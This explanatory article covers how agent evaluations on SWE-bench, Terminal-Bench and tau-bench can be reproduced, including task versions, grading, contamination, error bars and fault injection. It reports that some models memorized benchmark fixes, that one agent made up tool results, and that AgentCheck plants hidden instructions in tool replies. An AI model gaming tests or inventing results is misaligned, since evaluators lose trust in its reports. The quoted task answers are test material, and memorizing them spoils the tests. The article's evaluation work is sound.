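# Publishing seeds, task sets and harness code so that AI agent evaluations can be reproduced

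## What an agent evaluation consists of and what it means to reproduce one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a shop's order system, and acts over many steps to finish a task. An agent evaluation tests how well it does this. The evaluator gives the agent a list of tasks, checks each result and combines the results into a score, usually a percentage. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and companies rely on them to choose what to buy, mostly without having seen any of the test runs.

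An agent's score is harder for others to check than a score from earlier tests of language models, which mostly paired a question with an answer. An agent's score also depends on the software it worked in, the code that connected the model to its tools, the time limit, the method for judging success, and chance. An outsider checking the score may be unable to reproduce some of these conditions.

Much of the evidence on the subject comes from three benchmarks, which are public collections of tasks with a method of scoring.

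SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. The agent gets a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must edit the code so that tests it has not seen will pass. The 500 tasks come from the 2,294 that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected in *SWE-bench* (2023). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened tasks for unclear reports and unfair tests.

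Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. According to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, each task comes with its own container (an isolated, packaged copy of an operating system and its files), a test script and a worked solution.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a second language model and uses tools to change records while following a company policy. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, lists telephone support as a further domain.

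SWE-bench Verified is becoming outdated. Models' scores on it rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### One task from start to score

One of tau-bench's shop tasks, about a customer named Mei Davis, starts as a short structured text file. One half instructs the simulated customer, and the agent never sees it. Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both figures. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The other half of the file holds the answer, which consists of a single change to the shop's database (the return of the bottle) and two numbers that the agent has to mention, 54.04 and 41.64.

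Yao and colleagues revised the instruction over several rounds. In each, they ran a draft with an agent, read the record and tightened the wording, until they were sure that only one final database state was possible. They then ran every shop task more than 40 times and rechecked those with few or no successes.

The environment is everything the agent can act on. Here it includes a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, 15 tools written in Python (seven of which can change data), and a policy document. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, which is why Mei has to choose. The simulated customer is also part of the environment. The tools always give the same output for the same input, but the customer's phrasing varies from run to run. Anyone rebuilding this environment therefore needs the name and version of the model that plays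 Mei (originally gpt-4-0613) as well as the database, tools and policy.

The published task contains no injected errors. An evaluator who wanted to study how agents recover from errors could add one, for instance by making the return tool report a time-out on its first call or by giving the office chair a wrong price. An injected error has its own settings: which tool fails, at which call, with what message, and whether every run gets the same error. Programmers made the bugs in SWE-bench in the ordinary course of their work, so those bugs are not injected errors.

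The next component is the agent, which combines a model with code called a scaffold. The model only produces text. The scaffold supplies the prompts, offers the tools, executes the calls and feeds the results back. Another layer of code, the harness, sets up the task, starts the scaffold, enforces limits and records what happens. These terms are used loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that some products call everything except the model a harness, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the terms "agent harness" and "evaluation harness". Whatever the layers are called, it is useful to distinguish them because a score measures the model and scaffold together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The SWE-bench site therefore has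 one leaderboard for systems of any design and a "Bash Only" view for comparing models directly.

These two layers contain many settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, sets a minimum of five fields for rerunning an agent evaluation: the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), the maximum output length, the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. That seems too little, because a record can include all five and still omit what was inside the container. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls for more, including fixed versions of the model and the system, the tools and permissions, the computing resources, and the state the environment is reset to before each run.

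Each attempt at the task produces a rollout, the full record of what the agent did and the responses it received. In the Mei Davis example, the rollout includes every message to and from the customer, every tool call and its result, the timing, and how the conversation ended.

The grader turns this record into a verdict. In tau-bench it is a short program that multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

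$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first check is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required figures. The agent can reach this result by any route, in any tone, and look up any information along the way. It can even break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and accept it in exchange for a fast, objective grader.

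What remains is the reporting rule, a term from Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, for the procedure that makes a published score out of a batch of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Tau-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, estimates the chance that k attempts all succeed. The older pass@k estimates the chance that at least one does. Averaged over tasks, they are:

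$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

With three successes in four attempts, the plain success rate is 75%, pass^2 is 50% and pass@2 is 100%, all from the same four rollouts. The gap is large in practice. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring crashed runs. If an agent solves 69 of the 115 shop tasks and five runs crash, its score is 60% when the crashes count as failures and 62.7% when they are excluded.

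The other two benchmarks have the same parts in different files. The table uses the current format for Terminal-Bench tasks, which Harbor's *Overview* sets out. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the settings file.

| Part | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench, in the Harbor format |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Text of the original problem report | `instruction.md` |
| Environment | The project's code as it stood before the fix, in a container | `environment/`, usually with a recipe for building the container |
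| Limits and settings | In the harness and scaffold | `task.toml`: time limits, processor, memory, environment variables |
| Known solution | The change that the project's developers accepted | `solution/solve.sh` |
| Grader | Tests that failed before the fix and must now pass, plus tests that must not break | `tests/test.sh`, which writes a number to a reward file |

Harbor replaced an earlier Terminal-Bench format partly because task writers could mistakenly copy the tests into the container, where the agent could access them. The new layout prevents this, as Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains.

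### Recomputing, rerunning and replicating

The standard vocabulary for checking results does not fit agent evaluations very well. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the main professional society in computing, calls a result "reproduced" when another team gets it with the original materials and "replicated" when another team gets it with its own. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, so older computing papers may use them in the older sense. The US National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes a similar distinction, using "reproducibility" when the data and code are the same and "replicability" when new data are used to study the same question.

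For an ordinary statistical analysis this is enough, since running the code again on the same data should give the same number. An agent evaluation has a costly, partly random stage in the middle, and whether a checker repeats that stage matters a great deal. It therefore helps to distinguish recomputing a score from rerunning an evaluation, though both could be called "reproducing".

Recomputing a score means deriving it again from saved rollouts. This requires the rollouts, or at least whatever the grader reads, along with the grader and the reporting rule, but not the evaluated model. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a benchmark of legal texts, includes an unusually strict test of this. An AI agent in a container without network access received 64 sets of model predictions, the judge model's recorded decisions, the correct labels and the written metric definitions.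 It reproduced the paper's scores without the scoring code or any published numbers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, comes with a repository that has one row per run and a command for each headline claim, but leaves out 43 gigabytes of logs and container state. Readers can check the arithmetic and retrain programs that the agents delivered, but they cannot go through the full logs of how the agents arrived at them.

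If the recomputed score matches the published one, the published score follows from the records. A match is not evidence that the agent would score as well if run again, or that the evaluator didn't run five batches and keep only the best. A mismatch is often more useful, because it points to a scoring mistake, an unwritten rule or missing records, and a patient reader can usually find out which.

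Rerunning an evaluation means putting the same agent through the same tasks again. This requires the exact task set, the environments, any injected errors, the scaffold, the harness, all settings and random seeds (the numbers that start random-number generators), the grader and the reporting rule. The model must also still exist. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) observes that studies of commercial models fit neither ACM definition, partly because the models change between the original study and the repeat.

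Scores vary between runs even when a rerun uses all the original materials. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 rollouts from three models in two scaffolds and reports that single-run scores varied over ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from the model's choices. A rerun can therefore differ from the published score by two points and still count as a reproduction. A fifteen-point difference is a failure, but the cause could be a changed model, a missing setting or a lucky first result, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Even a successful rerun doesn't show that the test is sound, because it repeats every defect in the tasks and the grader.

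Replicating a result means testing the same claim on new tasks. This requires few files from the original evaluator, but the claim must be precise enough to test, and there must be a description of how the tasks were made. SWE-bench is well suited to replication. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes, kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and also changed the project's tests, then narrowed these to changes that made at least one test go from failing to passing. Another team can apply that procedure to other Python projects and check whether model A still beats model B. If it does, the claim holds beyond the original 2,294 tasks. If it does not, the new tasks may differ in kind, or the first result may have reflected familiarity with the old ones. The National Academies caution that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original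 result was right, and that one failure does not refute it.

### Lessons from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had these difficulties before language-model agents existed. The best-known account is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods. A follow-up, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

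The code mattered at least as much. Henderson and colleagues took three public implementations of the same algorithm and gave them the same network size and settings. On the running robot, the average final rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. A reader who knew only the algorithm's name could not have predicted which result to expect, and publications often left out the differences responsible. The lesson about unpublished code applies directly to agent evaluations. The seed's role is different, because in these experiments it affected how the program learned, whereas an agent evaluation usually starts from a finished model.

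*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that when published agents were rerun five times each, many of the originally reported accuracies were higher than the best of the five runs. Some of the causes were simple. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, lacks example tests for three of them. Some developers dropped problems and others wrote the missing tests, but the results went onto the same leaderboard. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, the copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent fails more when the posting tasks come one after another. At a cap of 4 dollars per task, a single pass through the full SWE-bench could cost more than 8,000 dollars, so few teams pay for several passes, and the variation between runs stays hidden.

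Their other complaint was about held-out sets, which are tasks that the evaluator keeps from developers and uses only for scoring. They judged that eight of 33 agent benchmarks had a suitable one or planned it. Another 17 had none and no indication that one would be added. They note that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The leading agent on WebArena, which scored 35.8%, was a milder case of this. It contained hand-written procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. That was legitimate for its developers' purposes, but it made the score a poor guide to how the agent would do on other websites.

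Kapoor and colleagues want common evaluation scripts so that others can repeat a result, and also advise benchmark makers to consider keeping the test tasks secret. These requests conflict for files like the one for Mei Davis, which is public along with the rest of tau-bench. Anyone can use that file to verify that an agent which returned the water bottle deserved its point. But a developer can also use it to write a rule that returns item 2366567022 whenever a customer gives that name, a model can learn the answer in training, and an agent with a web browser can find it during the test. If Yao and colleagues had kept the file private, these shortcuts would not be possible, but outsiders would have to take the score on trust.

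## Task sets: why the exact list and version of tasks must be known

Published scores on SWE-bench Verified do not always cover all 500 tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025, but that score covers only 477 tasks. OpenAI left out the other 23 because they could not run on its infrastructure (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025, footnote).

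That is about 357 solved tasks. GPT-5's score on the full set would be 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it solved them all. OpenAI itself calculated the lower bound for an earlier model, GPT-4.1, whose score drops from 54.6% to 52.1% when the omitted tasks count as failures.

A month after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had the 23 missing tasks working and switched to reporting on all 500, according to its *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. GPT-5 now scored 72.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. The new coding model, GPT-5-Codex, scored 74.5%. A reader comparing the two launch figures, 74.9% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex, would think the newer model slightly worse at fixing bugs, but on the same 500 tasks it scored 1.7 points higher. Some of GPT-5's 2.1-point fall may be ordinary variation between runs,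 and the fall is also consistent with the 23 tasks being harder than average.

Leaving tasks out can have little effect on a score. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page describes a 484-task version, which excludes 16 tasks that did not run reliably, for instance because their tests needed network access. GPT-5 Mini, the one model Epoch AI checked, scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks and 59.9% with them. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Results under the same benchmark name have come from at least four different task lists.

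OpenAI's footnote gives the identifiers of all 23 omitted tasks, such as `django__django-7530`. The list takes up only a few lines, and anyone with task-by-task results for another agent can use it to drop the same 23 tasks and compare the two agents on the remaining 477.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Tasks can also change while the list stays the same. Before releasing the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, its makers reviewed them by hand, checked them with language models and looked for ways to cheat on them. But within months the public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89, found that 28 needed repair, and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

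In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the tests disagreed. Twelve had drifted, meaning that something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Eight had limits on memory, time or other resources that were too tight. (A task can have more than one defect.)

The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) gives the number of drifted tasks as nine rather than twelve, and it differs from the paper on what was wrong with a task called query-optimize. According to the note, the tests expected output for one database system, Spark SQL, while the instructions asked for another, PostgreSQL. According to the paper, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. Both could be true, and readers can check by comparing the old and new files, which are public.

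Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, and moved up three places. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so this gain is equivalent to solving almost eleven more tasks.

In polyglot-c-py, the share of successful attempts rose from 5% to 80% after a repair to the tests, which had been rejecting valid solutions. Five tasks of this kind account for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates among the 28 repaired tasks. Some repairs lowered pass rates. The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because a broken build in the old version had left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, and they had accepted wrong output. Going by the published pass rates, agents gained an average of about four points over the 28 tasks together, but the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Nineteen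 of the repaired tasks were hard, and an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when one becomes solvable.

The agents' ranking stayed fairly similar after the repair. Spearman's correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). With 19 agents, that is about the correlation that would result if twelve of them each moved two places. One of the best agents therefore still beats one of the worst, but the repair can reverse the order of two agents with neighbouring ranks, which are the ones launch announcements mostly compare.

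Tasks can also be repaired in more than one way. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had already published its own corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Its changes to the containers alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where an instruction and its tests did not match, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They object that telling the agent what the tests check gives it part of the answer and makes the task easier than its author intended. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent not to open images or PDFs with a particular tool, which suits some agents and handicaps others. A score on "Terminal-Bench 2" could therefore refer to any of three task sets with the same 89 task names.

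### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to defective tasks, which caused many of the remaining failures, and to contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks in training.

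The evidence on defects comes from OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so the sample was not random. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious defects in 82 tasks, or 59.4% of the sample. In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description does not mention, so a working fix that calls the function anything else fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

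The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected for its audit. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The selection also favours one kind of defect because it excludes tasks whose tests were so loose that wrong fixes passed, which o3 would have appeared to solve every time.

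OpenAI checked GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination by using GPT-5 to question them about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Contamination makes the defects worse, because a model that has memorized the official fix can supply a name that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

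Later scores fit this account. The testing company Vals AI kept running the benchmark until performance levelled off, and its SWE-bench page lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 97%, as of 1 September 2026. On 500 tasks that means about 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 defective tasks, if their tests had not changed. Memorized solutions may explain much of this. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have written, in which case "almost impossible" was too strong a description of these tasks. OpenAI's post describes individual examples rather than listing all 82 tasks, so outsiders cannot easily check these explanations by scoring agents with and without them.

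OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that advice later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall, close to the share that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0. By then, the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

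### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even a task set without defects is only a sample. Its authors could have written or collected other tasks of the same kind, and an agent would have scored a little higher or lower on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the size of this effect. For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is:

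$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true rate is usually within about two standard errors of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 60% with n = 100, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 50% to 70%.

Most readers want to know whether agent A is better than agent B. The standard error of the difference between their scores is:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

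Here ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results, task by task. If each agent is tested on its own sample of tasks, ρ is zero, and the difference between two agents that each score near 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. If both attempt the same tasks, ρ is normally positive, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard error to 3.8 points.

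When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails contribute to the difference between their scores. Among 100 shared tasks, there would be about 48 of these if the agents' results were unrelated, and about 14 if the correlation were 0.7. The last column below shows the lead agent A needs for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

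| Two agents near 60%, 100 tasks each | Tasks that only one of them solves | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Not applicable | 6.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | About 24 | 4.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.7 | About 14 | 3.8 points | 7.4 points |

A correlation of 0.7 between two agents' results is fairly high if each agent attempts each task once. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many tests, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that the standard error of the difference is typically about as large as the standard error of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging several attempts per task reduces the random variation in both agents' results and so raises the correlation.

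Wang didn't have to run any agents on SWE-bench Verified because the leaderboard publishes which tasks each agent solved. Someone with only the two agents' overall percentages has to treat the samples as unrelated and use the first row of the table, even if both agents attempted the same tasks.

Published margins of error may leave out part of the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, the top two entries score 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. The formula above gives 3.9 points for a single pass over 89 tasks at that level. Running each task several times reduces this figure, but only the part due to the agent's variation between runs. The part due to the choice of these 89 tasks remains. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for confidence intervals that include only the variation between runs. However the leaderboard calculates its margins, the 0.3-point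 gap between first and second place is too small to show which entry is better. Many leaderboards give no margin at all, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) points out that a table of bare averages presents every gap as real.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but related tasks are not. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and an agent that understands Django well will probably do well on all the Django tasks. Wang's figures do not include this correction, but a reader who has the task list and the results can make it, because each task's identifier starts with the name of its project.

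### What outsiders cannot do with a private task set

Most of the evidence in this section exists because the tasks were public. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, Z.ai had already flagged 11, and other users had reported several more. Owners can also look for defects in private, and this has become cheap. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that looks for contradictions among a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment. Checking 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than 15 dollars. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the auditor found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. Task writers know what they meant, which makes it hard for them to notice what they forgot to write down, and they may be the only people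 who ever check a private set.

Without the task list, outsiders also cannot tell from a score how difficult the solved tasks were. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it published its reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer. Of the 500 tasks, they put 196 at under 15 minutes and only 45 at more than an hour. An agent could fail all 45 of the longest tasks and still score 91%.

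Readers cannot match a subset of tasks without the exact list. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random selection of 50 of the 500 tasks, for evaluators who cannot afford the full set. With 50 tasks, the standard error at a 60% score is 6.9 percentage points, so a result on the small set is weak evidence by itself. But because the 50 tasks are public, anyone can compare the result with another agent's results on the same tasks, taken from its run on the full 500, in a paired comparison.

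Publishing the task set also lets other people test later models on it. Vals AI could keep testing new models on SWE-bench Verified for months after OpenAI had lost interest in it. If the tasks are private, only their owner can add results for new models, so the series ends when the owner stops testing.

There are still good reasons to keep tasks private. OpenAI concluded from its contamination findings that the field needs more privately written tests, and the owner of a private set can use it to make sound comparisons. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, it also reported results on its own test of code refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), described the kinds of tasks and showed one example. GPT-5 scored 33.9% and GPT-5-Codex 51.3%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*. Since OpenAI has the tasks and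 both sets of results, it can make the paired comparison that gives the smallest error.

How far a reader should trust such a gap depends partly on the number of tasks. A difference of 17.4 points is two and a half standard errors with 100 tasks, even by the unpaired formula, which is hard to attribute to chance, but it is little more than one standard error with 20 tasks. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. The owner can disclose all of these, along with the number of tasks, without revealing anything about an individual task. The reader still has to take the owner's word that the tasks are sound and do not favour the owner's model. That requires a lot of trust when the owner is selling the model, and less when the owner is an independent tester with a held-out set.

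### What to release

For a public task set, the evaluator should publish the version of the set and the identifier of every task that counted towards the score. A version name is not enough, because the files can change while the name stays the same. Buchanan and colleagues want each release to have a number and to include a digest for every task, which is a short code computed from the task's files that changes whenever the files do.

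Terminal-Bench has since adopted a version numbering scheme that also shows whether old scores are still valid. A change in the first number means that the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so agents must run again. A change in the second means that only the grader has changed, so old attempts need regrading. A change in the third leaves old scores valid. The first number changed in version 4.0 because that version removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resource limits. It removed two of the eight because current models always solved them, which lowers the percentage score of every agent that used to pass them.

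Each excluded task needs a stated reason as well as an identifier. "Could not run on our infrastructure" is a fair reason if the evaluator settled the list before seeing any agent's results. Otherwise, it can hide a choice that makes one agent look better. Running the reference solution helps to check the reason, since a task whose own solution fails is broken for everyone. Buchanan and colleagues found that rerunning the reference solutions caught every case of drift, including cases that AI reviewers missed when they only read the files. But publishing solutions can make tasks unusable, and two of the eight tasks removed from Terminal-Bench 4.0 were removed because their solutions had become public.

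Per-task results are the easiest item to publish. For SWE-bench Verified, they fit in a file of 500 lines, one per task, that records whether each attempt passed or failed. An owner who keeps the tasks secret can publish the same file with neutral labels, such as "task 17", as long as each label always refers to the same task. Readers could then make paired comparisons between any two agents the owner has tested, without learning what the tasks contain.

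## Injected errors: why a score means little if the planted faults are unpublished

Planting errors in a test, like the tool time-out suggested for the Mei Davis task, is what engineers call fault injection. Its advantage over waiting for ordinary failures is that the evaluator knows exactly what is wrong and where, and so can tell whether the agent noticed. Readers of the score know what was wrong only if the evaluator publishes the faults. A complete task list is not enough, because the same 100 tasks can be easy with one set of faults and hard with another.

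### How evaluators plant a fault in a tool

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants faults in tau-bench's shop and airline environments. In one case, a customer asks the agent to change a flight. The agent calls the tool that updates the reservation, and the evaluator's code blocks the update but still returns `status: success`. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, the fault has misled it. The agent could have caught the error by looking up the reservation again, since the lookup tool still returns the old flight.

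To build such a case, the evaluator first picks where to put the fault, usually a particular call to a particular tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) always picks the first tool call of a run. After the model writes the call, Gurram's code replaces one argument with a wrong one, so a request for the weather in London becomes a request for the weather in Manchester. The evaluator also chooses the kind of fault and its parameters. Gurram's wrong dates are 180 days off, which an attentive agent has a fair chance of noticing. A date one day off would be the same kind of fault but probably a harder test.

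Testers also choose how long a fault lasts, which determines whether the test rewards an agent for trying again or for admitting that it has no answer. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a public workbench that changes the response to one tool call and leaves later calls alone. Its weakest agent, built on a Llama model, passed only three of ten scenarios with time-outs. Adding code that repeats failed calls raised its success rate on time-outs to 100%, because the repeated call went through. If the time-out had lasted for the whole run, the repeated calls would have failed too, and the agent could have passed only by admitting that it had no answer.

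Some planted faults make unfair tests because they have no bearing on the task or leave the agent no way to discover the truth. He et al. listed 602 candidates and went through them in a fixed order until they had 30 usable cases for each of four fault types. A case qualified only if they had a recorded example of how an agent could find contrary evidence with its ordinary tools before using the false information.

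They also tested an agent on a fault only if it had solved the same task without the fault. This is sensible, since a failure can't be attributed to the fault if the agent also fails without it, but it means that different agents are tested on different cases. The five agents each qualified for between 18 and 22 of the 30 shop cases, and anyone comparing two of them needs to know which cases each was tested on.

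During the run, everything except the fault should stay the same. AgentCheck first runs the agent normally and saves each tool response. It then runs the agent again, replaying the saved responses but changing exactly one. If the agent makes a call that has no saved response, the call goes to the real tool. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same saved responses, every pass or fail result was the same.

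Finally, the evaluator judges whether the agent noticed the fault, recovered from it or fell for it. To do this, the evaluator must check that the fault reached the agent. In Gurram's data, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of 175 runs, so there was almost nothing to corrupt. In about half of its runs it made up a result instead. Yet in an earlier analysis of the same data, it seemed to reject 95% of the wrong arguments.

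The method of judging can reverse the finding. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, one with a wrong argument and one without. The fault raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points when a program checked the tool calls and reported values, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models judged the answers. The error rate fell by 3.2 points under a crude text-matching rule. The panel and the text-matching rule compared each answer with a task description that did not contain the correct answer.

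Language-model judges are also more accurate when they are given a description of the fault. He et al. tested them on 120 rollouts that people had reviewed. With only the rollout, the tool descriptions and the airline's or shop's policy, one judge had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.64. With a description of the planted falsehood and of what would contradict it, the same judge scored 0.82. An outsider who has the saved rollouts but no description of the faults is in the same position as the judge when it scored 0.64.

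### The mix of faults

AgentCheck comes with 120 public scenarios, ten for each of twelve kinds of fault. Mazumder and Lia sort the faults into three groups. Tool-execution faults include time-outs, error messages, refused permissions and changed data formats. Data-quality faults are replies that look normal but are out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. Security faults include hidden instructions and false claims in a tool's reply.

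In one data-quality scenario, the agent has to report India's current population. The tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of 1.43 billion. Three of the five agents presented the old figure as current, and the other two gave the newer one.

On average, the five agents passed 92% of the tool-execution scenarios, 47.5% of the data-quality scenarios and 92% of the security scenarios. Suppose an evaluator uses only tool-execution and data-quality faults. With three of the former for every one of the latter, the average score is:

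$$0.75 \times 92\% + 0.25 \times 47.5\% \approx 81\%$$

With the proportions reversed, it is:

$$0.25 \times 92\% + 0.75 \times 47.5\% \approx 59\%$$

The agents are the same in both cases. The table gives the calculation for each agent, using the pass counts Mazumder and Lia published. Their two Gemini agents have different scaffolds but identical totals.

| Agent | Tool-execution faults passed | Data-quality faults passed | Score with a 75/25 mix | Score with a 25/75 mix |
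|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 91.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemini, either scaffold | 40 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 86.9% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | 26 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 56.9% | 40.6% |

Suppose one laboratory tests GPT-4.1 mini with the 75/25 mix and another tests DeepSeek with the 25/75 mix. GPT-4.1 mini scores 82.5% and DeepSeek scores 78.8%. A reader who sees only these scores would choose GPT-4.1 mini, although DeepSeek did equally well on tool-execution faults and almost twice as well on data-quality faults.

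The mix of faults can also change the ranking when all agents take the same test. DeepSeek leads for most mixes, but Gemini overtakes it once tool-execution faults make up more than about 91%. The Llama agent is last overall but first on security faults alone, with 38 of 40, though it leads by only one scenario, which could be chance. Naming the fault groups is not enough either, because results can differ within a group. Llama passed three of ten time-outs but all ten changed data formats, and both are tool-execution faults.

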